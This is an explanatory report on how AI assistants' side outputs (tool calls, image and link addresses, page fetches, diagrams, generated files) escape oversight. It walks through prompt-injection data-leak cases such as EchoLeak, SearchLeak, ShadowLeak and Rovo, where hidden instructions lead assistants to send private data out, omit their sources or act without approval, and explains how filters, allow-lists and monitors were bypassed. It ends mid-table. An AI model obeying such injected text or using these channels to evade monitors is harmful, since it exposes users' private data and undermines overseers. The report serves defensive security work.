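# Formatting, charts, summaries and tool calls as lightly overseen outputs of AI systems

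## What an AI system puts out besides its answer

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a large language model, which generates text, and ordinary software that shows the text to the user and acts on parts of it. Besides the written reply, which most users think of as the product, the system produces formatting, links, images, charts, files, notes for its own later use, and requests to other programs to search the web or send an email. The *primary answer* is the prose a user asked for and reads first. Everything else the system produces is an *auxiliary output*.

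Anyone who checks an AI system for errors or misuse by reading only its primary answer will miss problems in its auxiliary outputs. These outputs can leak private data, change a file or mislead a reader even when the answer looks good.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user gives an assistant access to a work mailbox and types "summarise my inbox and chart the traffic". To get the emails, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request that other software carries out. The model cannot open the mailbox itself. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on the Claude models, explains that the model "never runs anything on its own". The request contains the name of a tool and some arguments, for example a mail search and a range of dates. The application runs the search and adds the results to the conversation. The model may then write another tool call, and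 the process repeats until it writes a reply without one.

Who runs a tool affects who can check its calls. Usually the developer's own program runs the tool, so the developer can inspect a call before it runs. Anthropic's servers run web searches, page fetches and some code, and the developer's program usually receives a record of those calls after they have finished.

Mail tools can do more than read messages. For supported shared mailboxes in Outlook, OpenAI lists browsing folders, marking messages as read or unread, moving them, and sending plain-text email on the mailbox's behalf. To summarize messages, a model only needs to read them. If it also marked forty messages as read, the summary would look the same, and the owner might never open an important one.

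Users don't always see a tool call before it runs. OpenAI's permission settings for connected apps range from asking every time to allowing every supported action without another confirmation, an option limited to some apps and accounts. Eligible users can also set up a task that runs whenever a new Gmail message arrives, even when they are away, and stops for a human only if an action requires approval.

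OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* explains that for some tasks the model writes code in the programming language Python and runs it in a notebook, a workspace that keeps data and results together, to produce a static image or an interactive chart. The notebook cannot make requests to the outside web, so the code cannot send data out that way. The code or its assumptions can still be wrong, and OpenAI tells users to review both before they rely on the result. The model also makes choices that the user never asked about. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT picks a chart type if the user doesn't name one. A line chart of messages per day and a pie chart of messages per sender could both be accurate, but they would give a manager different ideas about what is wrong with the inbox.

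The model writes its reply as plain text with marks for headings, bold type, links and images. Software called the *renderer* turns this text into what appears on screen, fetching images and drawing diagrams. To fetch an image, the renderer contacts whatever address the model wrote, which can send out data contained in that address.

Some outputs remain after the conversation ends. OpenAI tells users of its Google apps that if they have switched on ChatGPT's Memory feature, eligible information from Gmail may help to personalise the assistant. ChatGPT can also use app data when it writes a web search, so a detail from a private email could end up in a query to a search engine. OpenAI logs all app calls for business customers that use its compliance tools.

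One short request can therefore produce all of the following.

| Output | Who or what takes it in | What it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Summary text | The user | A belief about which messages need a reply |
| Formatting and links | The renderer, then the user | More attention to some messages than others; a visit to a web page |
| Image address | The renderer | A request to an outside server |
| Mailbox tool call | The application and the mail server | A message moves, changes status or goes out |
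| Chart and the code behind it | The notebook, then the user | A new file; a belief about the traffic |
| Web search query | A search engine | Private details reach another company |
| Approval request | The user | A click that releases an action |
| Memory note | The model, in later conversations | A different answer next week |
| Log entry | An administrator or an automated check | An investigation, if anyone looks |

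### Effects on machines and effects on readers

A *channel* is a path by which an output can affect a machine or a person. An output can send a request or change a file whether or not anyone believes it, but it affects readers through their judgement, as when they form a belief, give a rating or approve an action.

Security specialists already use a version of this split. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, part of a widely used list of risks in AI applications, covers software that passes a model's output to other software without enough checking. OWASP treats "overreliance", people's excessive trust in what a model writes, as a separate problem. In two of the LLM05 examples, damage can occur without anyone reading the output. In one, a user asks a chat feature for a database query that deletes every table, and the application runs it. In the other, a model's text goes directly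 into a system shell, the program through which a computer takes commands.

A single field can also make an otherwise sensible request harmful. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), which describes a method for generating safety tests, gives the example of an AI agent that transfers money to an out-of-date account number. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal with limited human involvement.) The agent's language may be polite and accurate throughout, so a filter that looks for harmful language would miss the mistake, which is in the choice of recipient.

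Approvals connect the two kinds of effect, because the text of a request influences the user's decision and the user's click lets the system act. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes one such approval. The user opened the details of the email that ChatGPT planned to send, read it, and clicked "Allow". The email arrived seconds later, though ChatGPT could not add the attachment. The protection depended on what the box showed and how patiently the user read it.

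Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that chatbots often cause harm when people act on what the model wrote, whereas agents can cause harm directly. This contrast is between products, but the inbox assistant can cause harm in both ways within one request, so classifying a whole product as a chatbot or an agent does not determine which of its outputs need checking.

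### Instructions from outsiders

Anyone can send an email, and the assistant reads what arrives. This allows *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate puts invisible text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model treats that text as an instruction, although the recruiter meant the whole CV as data.

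The weakness is hard to remove because a language model receives commands and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. A database can keep the two strictly apart, which is how programmers brought SQL injection, an older and similar attack on websites, under control. Training and labelling can make a model less likely to obey a stranger's email, but nothing inside the model enforces the boundary. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises designers to limit what a misled model can do. On this view, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. The article recommends a rule of thumb that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. For example, a model that reads mail from strangers should not have tools that the user would refuse to a stranger.

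That rule would exclude much of what makes the assistant attractive. It also shows why a good summary is weak evidence that the request went well. A successful injection can leave the summary intact, and the attacker may prefer this, since a user with a satisfactory answer has little reason to check the system's other outputs.

### Monitors and coverage

A *monitor* is a person, rule or model that inspects an AI system's behaviour and can flag or block it. Examples are a user who reads an approval box and a filter that scans replies for card numbers. *Coverage* is the share of consequential outputs that a monitor inspects. Suppose the inbox request produces a summary, a chart, a memory note and seven tool calls that change something in the mailbox. A monitor that reads only the summary inspects one of the ten outputs, so its coverage is 10%, however well it judges summaries.

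Coverage depends on which outputs someone decides are consequential, and reasonable people will disagree about that. It also doesn't measure whether the monitor recognises problems in the outputs it checks. David C suggests that developers log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including a model's full input and output, its tool use and its requests to other programs. Attackers usually need several attempts, and failed tool calls may reveal them early, but a log adds to coverage only once a person or program reads it.

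### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a closely related problem. A customer runs someone else's program, the "service", on a shared computer and has to give it confidential data. Lampson asked how the customer could stop the service from passing that data to the service's owner.

A user can read a bad inbox summary and reject it, but will generally see no sign that the system also sent a stray request to an outside server. Other services can harm their customers in the same two ways. Customers can complain about bad work because they have the results as evidence, but they generally can't tell when a service has leaked their information.

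Lampson sorted the escape routes into three kinds:

- *Storage channels* use places where the service can write and an outsider can later read. The service might save the customer's data to a file in its owner's directory, where the owner collects it at leisure.
- *Legitimate channels* carry information that the owner is supposed to get. Lampson's example is the bill. The owner needs a copy, and the service can encode data in it, perhaps in the exact amount charged.
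- *Covert channels* were never meant to carry information at all. A service can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy reading and writing, which changes how the whole machine performs. Another program watches the performance and decodes the message, slowly.

Later security researchers came to call storage channels covert as well, so the term is often broader than it was in 1973.

Cutting the service off from every other program would solve the problem, but Lampson thought this impractical. He proposed "masking" for the legitimate and covert channels, which means that the customer determines what goes into them. For instance, the customer can calculate the bill, and the service can refuse the job if the amount is wrong, as with industrial purchase orders. For covert channels, the operating system might have to slow the program down or generate pointless disk activity, which could be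 very inefficient. Accepting some leakage and limiting its rate would waste fewer resources. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, cautions that limiting how much data leaks may not limit the harm, since the harm can come from a single yes or no about a person.

Most auxiliary outputs of an AI assistant correspond to Lampson's storage and legitimate channels. A memory note is a storage channel, while an outgoing email or an image fetch is a legitimate one. The timing of tool calls would be a covert channel. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in even a moderately complex system. For auxiliary outputs, a security team can make a decent start on the list from the product's help pages, because companies advertise and explain these features. Getting somebody to look at what passes through them is harder. Review still matters because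 a documented feature can carry something nobody intended, as the bill does in Lampson's example.

The comparison is limited because Lampson was concerned with secrets getting out, while a misleading chart or an email to the wrong client can do harm without any leak. Confinement is one part of the problem with auxiliary outputs, alongside unwanted actions and false beliefs.

### The claim in two parts

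People who worry about auxiliary outputs claim that oversight concentrates on the primary answer and that the neglected outputs have real effects. Either claim could be true without the other, since a neglected output might be harmless and a dangerous one might already get plenty of scrutiny.

The way developers divide up a model's output offers some support for the first. OpenAI (2025) trained its gpt-oss models to put text into three "channels", a narrower use of the word than the one above. "Final" holds the answer for the user, "analysis" holds the model's reasoning, and "commentary" usually holds calls to tools that developers define. OpenAI warns that the reasoning does not meet the safety standards of the final text and that developers should avoid showing it to users. OpenAI still uses a version of this division. In *Cancel a response*, a page of its reference for programmers, an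 assistant's message can be labelled "commentary" or "final_answer". This evidence is suggestive at most, because developers could train reasoning to a lower standard and still inspect it closely, and the warning does not cover tool calls in the commentary channel.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) observes that widely used safety benchmarks measure harmful text, but a model that refuses in text may still make unsafe tool calls. Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than its underlying model, for only four of the 30 agents they examined. They relied on public information and correspondence with developers, so companies may well run tests that the index does not include.

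The best evidence that tool calls receive some oversight comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses 998,481 tool calls by customers' software. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Human involvement was less common on harder tasks, appearing in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this pattern as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

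On the second claim, the same data suggest that most tool calls do little lasting damage. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. A typical example was sending an email to a customer. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions, some of the actions may have been simulations, and Anthropic could not see whether its customers had people reviewing the work later.

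## Images, links and page fetches that send data out

An AI assistant can leak private data to an outsider while displaying an ordinary answer, and nobody can take the data back afterward. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers demonstrated such leaks in products from Microsoft, Anthropic, Atlassian and several other companies.

### How displaying an answer sends data

A web address names a server and usually adds some text, such as the location of a page or the words of a search. When a browser requests the address, it sends this text to the server, and most servers log it. Whoever runs the server can then read the text, even if there is no page or picture at that address.

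With an image, a leak takes four steps:

1. While doing what the user asked, the model reads both private data and a prompt injection, for example in two emails from the same inbox.
2. The model writes an answer that includes an image. The image's address names the attacker's server and contains some of the private data.
3. The renderer requests the address to get the picture.
4. The attacker's server logs the request, and the attacker reads the data in the log.

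The attacker never needs the user's password or direct access to the assistant. The software developer Simon Willison collects many such cases in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to communicate with outsiders.

A link can leak the same data, but the browser requests its address only after the user clicks. The user therefore has a chance to notice that the link looks out of place, although its visible text may hide the address. Browsers normally load images automatically, so the user has no such chance with an image.

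Many assistants also have a tool that opens web pages for the model to read. In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) describes Claude's version as read-only by design, meaning it can read a page but not fill in a form or change anything. To read a page, however, the tool has to send the page's address in the same kind of request that a browser uses to load an image. The website's owner may learn something about the user from that request, even though the site itself is unchanged.

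An image request normally comes from the user's own device, while a page fetch often comes from the AI company's servers. *ShadowLeak*, a demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, used a page fetch. A hidden instruction in an email led the research agent to search a Gmail inbox for sensitive data and visit a web address that contained the data. Its researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that such a request might appear in neither the user's browser nor an employer's monitoring software.

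### How much an address can hold

A web address doesn't need to be long to do damage. If an attacker encodes data using upper- and lower-case letters, the ten digits, a hyphen and an underscore, each character is one of 64 symbols and carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits. A thousand characters carry 6,000 bits, or 750 bytes, enough for somewhat over 100 words of plain English.

Many valuable secrets are much shorter. A six-digit login code is one of a million possibilities, so it contains log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9 bits. Four characters are enough to encode it, because they allow almost 16.8 million combinations (64⁴), while three allow only 262,144 (64³).

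| Private fact | Information | Characters needed |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 bit | 1 |
| A date of birth within the last 100 years | about 15.2 bits | 3 |
| A six-digit login code | about 19.9 bits | 4 |
| Any 16-digit number | about 53.2 bits | 9 |
| 750 bytes of text | 6,000 bits | 1,000 |

These figures assume efficient encoding, which an attacker may not use. In plain text, the login code is six characters long, still shorter than most image file names.

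A limit on the length of addresses would slow the theft of whole documents but would do little to protect passwords and codes, which are short. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) proposes, among other defences, a check for unusually long answers and random-looking strings. This could catch the theft of a large amount of data, but four odd characters in an image address would be hard to distinguish from those in thousands of legitimate addresses.

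### Images in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft about a flaw they called EchoLeak. An attacker only had to email an employee. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal material and follow the email's instructions. Its answer then contained an image address with private data in it.

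According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the leak could expose anything in Copilot's context at the time, including the chat history, retrieved emails and files, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The user would have seen very little. Reddy and Gujral compare the visible result to a broken link or image, and SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that administrators would have had no visual sign of the leak.

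Researchers describe EchoLeak as "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack still required someone to use Copilot and Copilot to retrieve the malicious email, but those conditions are a weak safeguard for people who use an assistant every day.

Copilot had several defences, and the attack got past each of them. A classifier meant to catch prompt injections missed the email. A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only some link formats. The browser blocked images from servers that Microsoft had not approved, but one approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch outside pages on request. Copilot normally mentions its sources, but it followed the email's instruction to leave the email out.

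The researchers first got a working link, which the user had to click. They then replaced it with an image, which the browser would load automatically. An approved SharePoint service could pass the request on, but only if the user accepted an invitation from the attacker. The final version used the Teams service, which needed no invitation. Each change removed a step the user might have noticed, while the private data and the written answer could stay the same.

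Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final fix to May 2025, about four months after the report. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip certain links and embedded images from external material, and reported options to keep Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. These options make the assistant safer, but it may then miss a customer's email that the user wanted it to consider.

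A year later, the security company Varonis used another image to get data out of Copilot's enterprise search feature. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how the attacker sends the victim a link to a real Microsoft website, with instructions in the part of the link meant for a search query. After a single click, Copilot searches the victim's mailbox and puts what it finds into an image address. Tools that block links to suspicious websites would have had no basis for blocking this one.

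The attacker could reach whatever the signed-in employee could reach through Copilot, including email, calendar entries and company files. Varonis demonstrated the theft of an email's title, which can contain a login code. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that such codes often stay valid for several minutes. The victim would have seen Copilot working for a moment and then perhaps an odd-looking answer.

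SearchLeak also exploited the fact that Copilot displayed its output before cleaning it. Microsoft converted potentially dangerous formatting into harmless text only after Copilot had finished writing, and by then the browser had already requested the image. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists the problem as fully mitigated, with no action required from customers, but does not explain what the company changed.

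### Page-fetching tools in Claude and Rovo

Claude keeps a summary of a user's recent conversations, updates it daily, and can search the full conversation history. A hostile website could try to steal this data through the tool that Claude uses to open web pages. Anthropic had blocked the simplest method by preventing the tool from opening addresses that Claude composed itself. The tool accepted only addresses that appeared in the user's message, in search results, or as links on a page it had already opened.

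Paul's July 2026 report showed that links on the pages Claude opened were enough to leak data. A website's owner chooses its links and can learn something from which one Claude opens, so none of the addresses has to include anything private. A choice among 27 links, for instance, can reveal up to log₂ 27 ≈ 4.8 bits. In one test, Claude revealed a ten-character name over ten requests.

In the complete demonstration, the site obtained Paul's name, home town and employer while the conversation on the screen looked innocuous. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, adds that the site showed its instructions only to Claude's page-fetching software, so anyone checking the site would have had trouble finding them.

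Anthropic responded by removing the tool's ability to follow links found on the pages it opens. This closes the route that Paul used but makes Claude a less capable browser. When Anthropic released a version of the tool for developers in September 2025, its documentation had already listed addresses from earlier page fetches as acceptable and warned of a "residual risk". The rule against composed addresses still helped, because it forced an attacker to extract data in small pieces instead of all in one request.

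Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, lacked even that rule, according to the security firm PromptArmor. Rovo works across Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores internal documents, and can connect to other companies' products. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a case in which a user uploads a file with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo collects tickets and documents, adds their contents to an outside web address, and opens it without asking for approval. The user later sees the suggested ticket changes in the chat, but no trace of the leak.

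Administrators could turn off web search in Rovo, but PromptArmor found that this did not stop the attack because the tool that opens web pages stayed on. An administrator might reasonably have assumed that an assistant without web search could not contact outside websites, and Atlassian's description of the setting did not make clear whether it could. The Hacker News (2026) questions PromptArmor's use of "zero-click" for this case, since the user has to upload the file and make a request. More precisely, the data leaks without any further approval after that request.

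Varonis reported another way to get data out of Rovo the same week. As in SearchLeak, the attacker put instructions into a link, this time to Atlassian's own website. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) explains that one click placed these instructions in a chat under the victim's account, without a warning, a request for confirmation or a label showing where they came from. The data could then be sent out through Rovo's research agent, which can browse websites by itself. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, adds that the records left behind resembled ordinary research activity.

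The link flaw also appears in *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, loacker's report on Bugcrowd, a service through which companies receive and reward security reports. The report demonstrates stealing a private API key, a kind of password for software, from a Confluence page. The same method worked against Jira and against connected SharePoint and Outlook accounts. Atlassian changed its servers so that these links no longer start an attacker's instructions automatically. It is unclear whether that change affects attacks through uploaded files, which do not need a special link.

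Companies that use Rovo can still limit what an attack could reach. Atlassian turns Rovo on by default for its paid Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans, but administrators can block it for individual applications. But if a site has several Jira applications, Rovo's search and chat remain available there until administrators block Rovo for all of them. Varonis recommends disconnecting unused services and preventing the assistant from accessing legal, personnel and financial material.

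### Removing addresses and restricting image loading

The simplest fix is to remove outside addresses from an answer before anyone sees it. After a researcher showed that GitLab's coding assistant, Duo, could leak private code through images, GitLab restricted Duo's links and images to trusted domains. But users often want links to other websites, for example to check a claim.

EchoLeak shows why the removal has to be thorough. Formatting languages usually offer several ways to write the same link or image, and a filter that misses one of them can still let data out. Reddy and Gujral suggest allowing a small set of safe formatting and removing everything else. Developers then don't have to anticipate every dangerous variation, although users may lose some formatting they like.

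Most assistants display an answer while the model is still writing it, and the browser can request an image as soon as it appears in full. A filter that runs only at the end may remove the image after the request has already sent out a stolen login code. GitLab Duo had a related weakness, in which displaying an answer gradually could let dangerous web code get past a filter. Varonis therefore recommends cleaning text at the moment of display. In practice, the software may have to hold back part of an answer until it can tell whether that part contains an image.

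Some services use an *image proxy*, a server that fetches pictures on the user's behalf. This hides the user's IP address from the website, but if the proxy requests whatever URL the model wrote, the attacker's server still receives the full URL, including any data in it. A signed proxy accepts only requests that carry a valid digital signature, often with a time limit. Its protection depends on which images the company signs, because software that signs every image in an answer would approve the attacker's image too.

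A *content security policy* is a set of rules that a website gives the browser, which can include a list of the servers from which the page may load images. The browser applies this list whatever the model writes, so the policy can stop a leak even when the prompt injection goes undetected. Reddy and Gujral expect strict policies and signed proxies to stop automatic image leaks, but they do not expect labelling text as untrusted to be enough. This is a reasoned judgement about EchoLeak, as they ran no experiments.

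These policies also leave gaps. A list of permitted image servers does not stop a user from clicking a link, and a browser's rules do not affect a page fetch that starts on the AI company's servers. Phone apps need their own protection. Anthropic fixed a data leak through images in Claude's iOS app in 2024, after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported it.

Data can also leave when the user opens the output in another program. In May 2026, Willison described a case in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. A message could contain an outside image, and opening the message sent a request to the attacker's server. The image's address could include a link that let the attacker download the user's files. Checking only the chat window or the email's recipient would have missed the problem.

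### Weak entries on allow-lists

Content security policies and page-fetching tools often rely on an *allow-list*, which permits the listed destinations and refuses all others. A short list is much safer than open access to the web, but each entry needs scrutiny because the list only controls which server the assistant or browser contacts, and that server may contact others.

SearchLeak used Bing in this way. Microsoft's policy permitted images from Bing, whose search-by-image feature fetches a picture from an address that the user supplies. The victim's browser sent Bing a request containing the attacker's address, and Bing's servers contacted the attacker. The browser had followed the policy, which does not apply to requests from Bing's own servers. The Teams service in EchoLeak had the same weakness.

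Microsoft might have anticipated the later problem. Ravia's 2025 account of EchoLeak lists almost 30 distinct image sources that Copilot's page permitted, including Bing. Microsoft may have closed the route through Teams without checking whether other services on the list could also send data out. Varonis advises companies to treat any permitted service that fetches addresses for its users as a possible leak.

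A permitted service can also leak data by storing it where an attacker can read it later, much like Lampson's storage channels. The email assistant Superhuman permitted images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, so an image request could submit private email to an attacker's form. Google's programming tool Antigravity permitted a website designed to record the requests it receives.

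Anthropic's own service gave attackers a similar way to send data out. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* showed that a manipulated Claude could upload a user's file to an attacker's Anthropic account. In January 2026, PromptArmor demonstrated the same method in Claude Cowork, which limited outside connections but permitted Anthropic's address. A company cannot judge from the domain alone whether such a request is safe, because the user and the attacker are both customers of the same service. It would also have to check whose account receives the data.

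Lists also go out of date. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, left a domain on its list after the registration expired. Researchers registered the domain and received customer data through an image. Salesforce corrected the list and added a separate check on the addresses its AI agents may produce.

When OpenAI gave its Codex programming agent internet access in June 2025, it kept access off by default and let users choose permitted domains. One ready-made list contained 71 domains that programmers commonly need. Users could also limit Codex to requests that retrieve information. This makes it harder to send out a large file, but a request for a page or an image can still carry data in its address.

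### Severity ratings and vendors' replies

Security specialists often rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. Microsoft scores flaws in its own products, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) may publish a separate assessment. Bugcrowd instead uses priority levels from P1 (most urgent) to P5 (least urgent).

| Case | Severity | Known real attacks | Repair |
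|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft: Critical, 9.3; NVD: High, 7.5 | Microsoft found no evidence of any | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft: Critical, 6.5; NVD: High, 7.5 | Microsoft lists none | By 4 June 2026 |
| Claude's memory | No score in Willison's account; no bounty | None in Willison's account | By 15 July 2026 |
| Rovo, through a link | Bugcrowd: P2, with a $6,000 reward | None in the published reports | 8 July 2026 |
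| Rovo, through a file | No score in PromptArmor's report | None in the published reports | Unconfirmed on 8 August 2026 |

Microsoft rated SearchLeak "Critical" using its own severity labels, which are separate from its numerical score of 6.5, in the medium range. The NVD scored it 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) attributes the difference to a disagreement about whether the attack needs any action from the user. The change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) confirms that the two assessments are otherwise identical. Microsoft's assumption that the user must act fits the demonstration better, because the victim had to click on a link. The Next Web reported that the NVD also gave 6.5, but the change history shows the NVD's 7.5 from 8 June.

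The damage to a particular company is hard to estimate from any of these numbers, because in all five cases the attacker gets whatever the victim's assistant can access. That might be a few harmless task lists or a finance director's mailbox.

The absence of known attacks is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on who looked for them. Microsoft runs Copilot and can search its own records, so its statements carry some weight. For Rovo, The Hacker News notes that the two reports contain no evidence of real attacks, which does not establish that there were none. Searching Rovo's records for attacks would be harder because a leak is difficult to distinguish from ordinary research.

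Vendors have disagreed about whether these leaks are flaws. Google classed a report about image leaks in Antigravity as "intended behavior". It also listed data theft through the product's browsing agent among the "known issues" it was working to fix, so further reports were ineligible for a reward. xAI closed a set of reports about its Grok assistant, including some about leaks, as "Informational". Cursor, which makes a programming tool, called one leak through connected services a known issue and advised users to connect only to sources with trustworthy content.

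These replies have some logic, since a browser that loads an image is working as designed, and a company can't promise that a model will never follow a malicious instruction. But the user did not ask to send private data to a stranger, and other companies changed similar behaviour once they learned of it. Superhuman, for example, treated its leak as a high priority and issued a fix. Cursor's advice is also hard to follow, because an assistant that reads support tickets or email will read text from people nobody has vetted.

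Anthropic first closed a report about file uploads to an attacker's account, then confirmed on 30 October 2025 that such leaks were within the scope of its security programme and that it should not have closed the case.

Atlassian accepted and paid for the report about malicious links, but took eight months to finish the fix, from November 2025 to July 2026. PromptArmor notified the company of the file-based attack on 23 May 2026, received a case number two days later, and followed up in June and July. After hearing nothing more, it published the details on 5 August, while the attack still worked.

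## Charts, diagrams and generated files

An image from the web can leak data through its URL. Charts, diagrams and files give an attacker more opportunities, because other software has to execute the model's output before there is anything to see. In 2025 and 2026, researchers extracted private data through a diagram, saved Office documents and the environments where assistants run code.

### How an assistant makes a chart

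A language model produces text, so a chart starts as text too. To chart the traffic in an inbox, the model might write a short Python program that counts the messages per day and plots the counts. For a flowchart, it might write a description in a diagram language. Other software does the rest:

1. The model writes the program or description.
2. An *interpreter*, software that carries out such text, runs it. Python usually runs on the AI company's servers in a *container*, an isolated environment that should keep the code away from the internet and from other customers' data. Diagram languages usually run in the user's browser.
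3. The chart appears in the chat, or the assistant saves it as a file.
4. Other software may open the file later, such as a colleague's spreadsheet program or a cloud service that indexes new documents.

A program that draws a chart can also read files or try to contact another computer while it runs. A finished diagram can contain a working link. A saved file can cause software not involved in the conversation to contact an outside server, perhaps after the user has left.

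| Output | What the model writes | What usually runs or opens it | What can happen besides drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart made with code | A Python program | A container on the company's servers | The program reads other files or contacts another computer |
| Mermaid diagram | A description of boxes and arrows | The user's browser | A click on a box opens a link |
| Web page | HTML, often with JavaScript | The user's browser | Scripts run and send requests |
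| Vector graphic | A list of shapes | A browser or drawing program | Links work, and scripts sometimes run |
| Spreadsheet | Values and formulas | A spreadsheet program | Formulas recalculate, and some fetch data from the web |
| Word or PDF document | Text, formatting and links | A word processor or a cloud service | Software contacts an address in the document |

Mermaid is a JavaScript tool that turns text definitions into flowcharts and other diagrams, according to BeyondMachines. For example, the line "Inbox --> Reply" produces two boxes with an arrow between them. Users can also change a diagram's colours and attach links to its boxes, which is useful in an organisation chart where each box leads to a team's page.

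### Web pages, vector graphics and spreadsheets

A web page is the most flexible of these outputs, since it can be a calculator, a game or an interactive chart, but it is also a program that nobody has checked. ChatGPT therefore shows such pages, called HTML previews, in a restricted frame with a different web address. The browser treats the preview as a separate website, so the preview cannot read the ChatGPT page around it.

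In October 2026, the security company Parameter found a way out of that frame. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) explains that an attacker could publish a ChatGPT conversation through the normal sharing feature and send someone the link. If the recipient was signed in, opening the link ran the attacker's code with the recipient's access to ChatGPT. The code could list and read private conversations and send their contents to an outside server.

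The attack combined a preview with an interactive graph in the same conversation. Each feature looked harmless on its own, but the graph loaded a maths library that accepted messages from other parts of the page without checking their source, so testing either feature alone could have missed the problem. OpenAI rated the report P1, the most urgent level, and fixed the flaw on 26 October. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, thought the $5,000 reward a bit low for such a serious flaw. O'Shei (2026), in *ChatGPT share links bypassed sandboxes through math embeds*, expects similar trouble elsewhere as chat windows start running graphs, apps and previews side by side. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI has also patched a leak through HTML in ChatGPT's restricted Lockdown Mode.

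Vector graphics carry some of the same risk. SVG, the usual format on the web, is a text file that lists shapes and their positions, so a language model can write one directly. The file can contain links and scripts. Browsers do not run the scripts when a page, such as a chat interface, loads the file as an ordinary image, but they may run them when a page includes the SVG code in its own HTML or when a user opens the file in its own tab.

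In a spreadsheet, a cell that displays 42 may hold the number or a formula that produces it. A reviewer who reads only the displayed values will not see the formulas, and a formula that uses today's date may give a different result next week. Excel and Google Sheets also have functions that load data or images from a web address, so opening or recalculating a file can send a request to an outside server. Both programs have warnings and restrictions for these requests, but they probably work best on files from strangers, since a user who has just asked an assistant for a spreadsheet has reason to trust the file and click through the warnings.

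### A login button in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In October 2025, the security researcher Adam Logue described a leak through Mermaid diagrams in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker hid instructions in an Office document. When a user asked Copilot to summarise the document, Copilot followed the instructions, collected recent emails and drew a diagram that looked like a login button. According to daily.dev's summary of Logue's work, the button was a link whose address contained the emails, and clicking it sent them to the attacker's server.

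Logue's version wrote the emails in hexadecimal, which uses two characters for each byte. An address with 1,000 hexadecimal characters holds 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words of English, which is enough for a short email.

The user had to click a login button, and having to click normally gives people a chance to notice something odd. But someone who asks about a company document and sees a request to log in may well conclude that the document is confidential and that clicking is a normal step. Red Hot Cyber's *A serious bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot leads to data exfiltration* (2025) notes that the attack needed nothing further from the user.

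Microsoft fixed the flaw by stopping users from interacting with dynamic content in the diagrams that Copilot displays. Copilot could still draw a flowchart, and presumably still something that looked like a button, but clicking it no longer did anything. This protection does not depend on Copilot recognising a malicious document. Users lose the legitimate links in their diagrams, which is a small loss for most of them. Logue received no reward because Microsoft's bounty programme did not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot at the time.

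### ReLeak

The team that discovered EchoLeak, the 2025 image leak in Copilot, now works at Cato Networks, a security company that bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, the team published three more Copilot leaks, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents as a follow-up one year later.

All three attacks start when an employee receives an email containing hidden instructions. The employee does not have to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot may retrieve the email and follow the instructions, using the employee's access to company data. The data can then leak in any of three ways.

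| Exit | Identifier | Severity | Repaired in 2026 | Time from report to repair |
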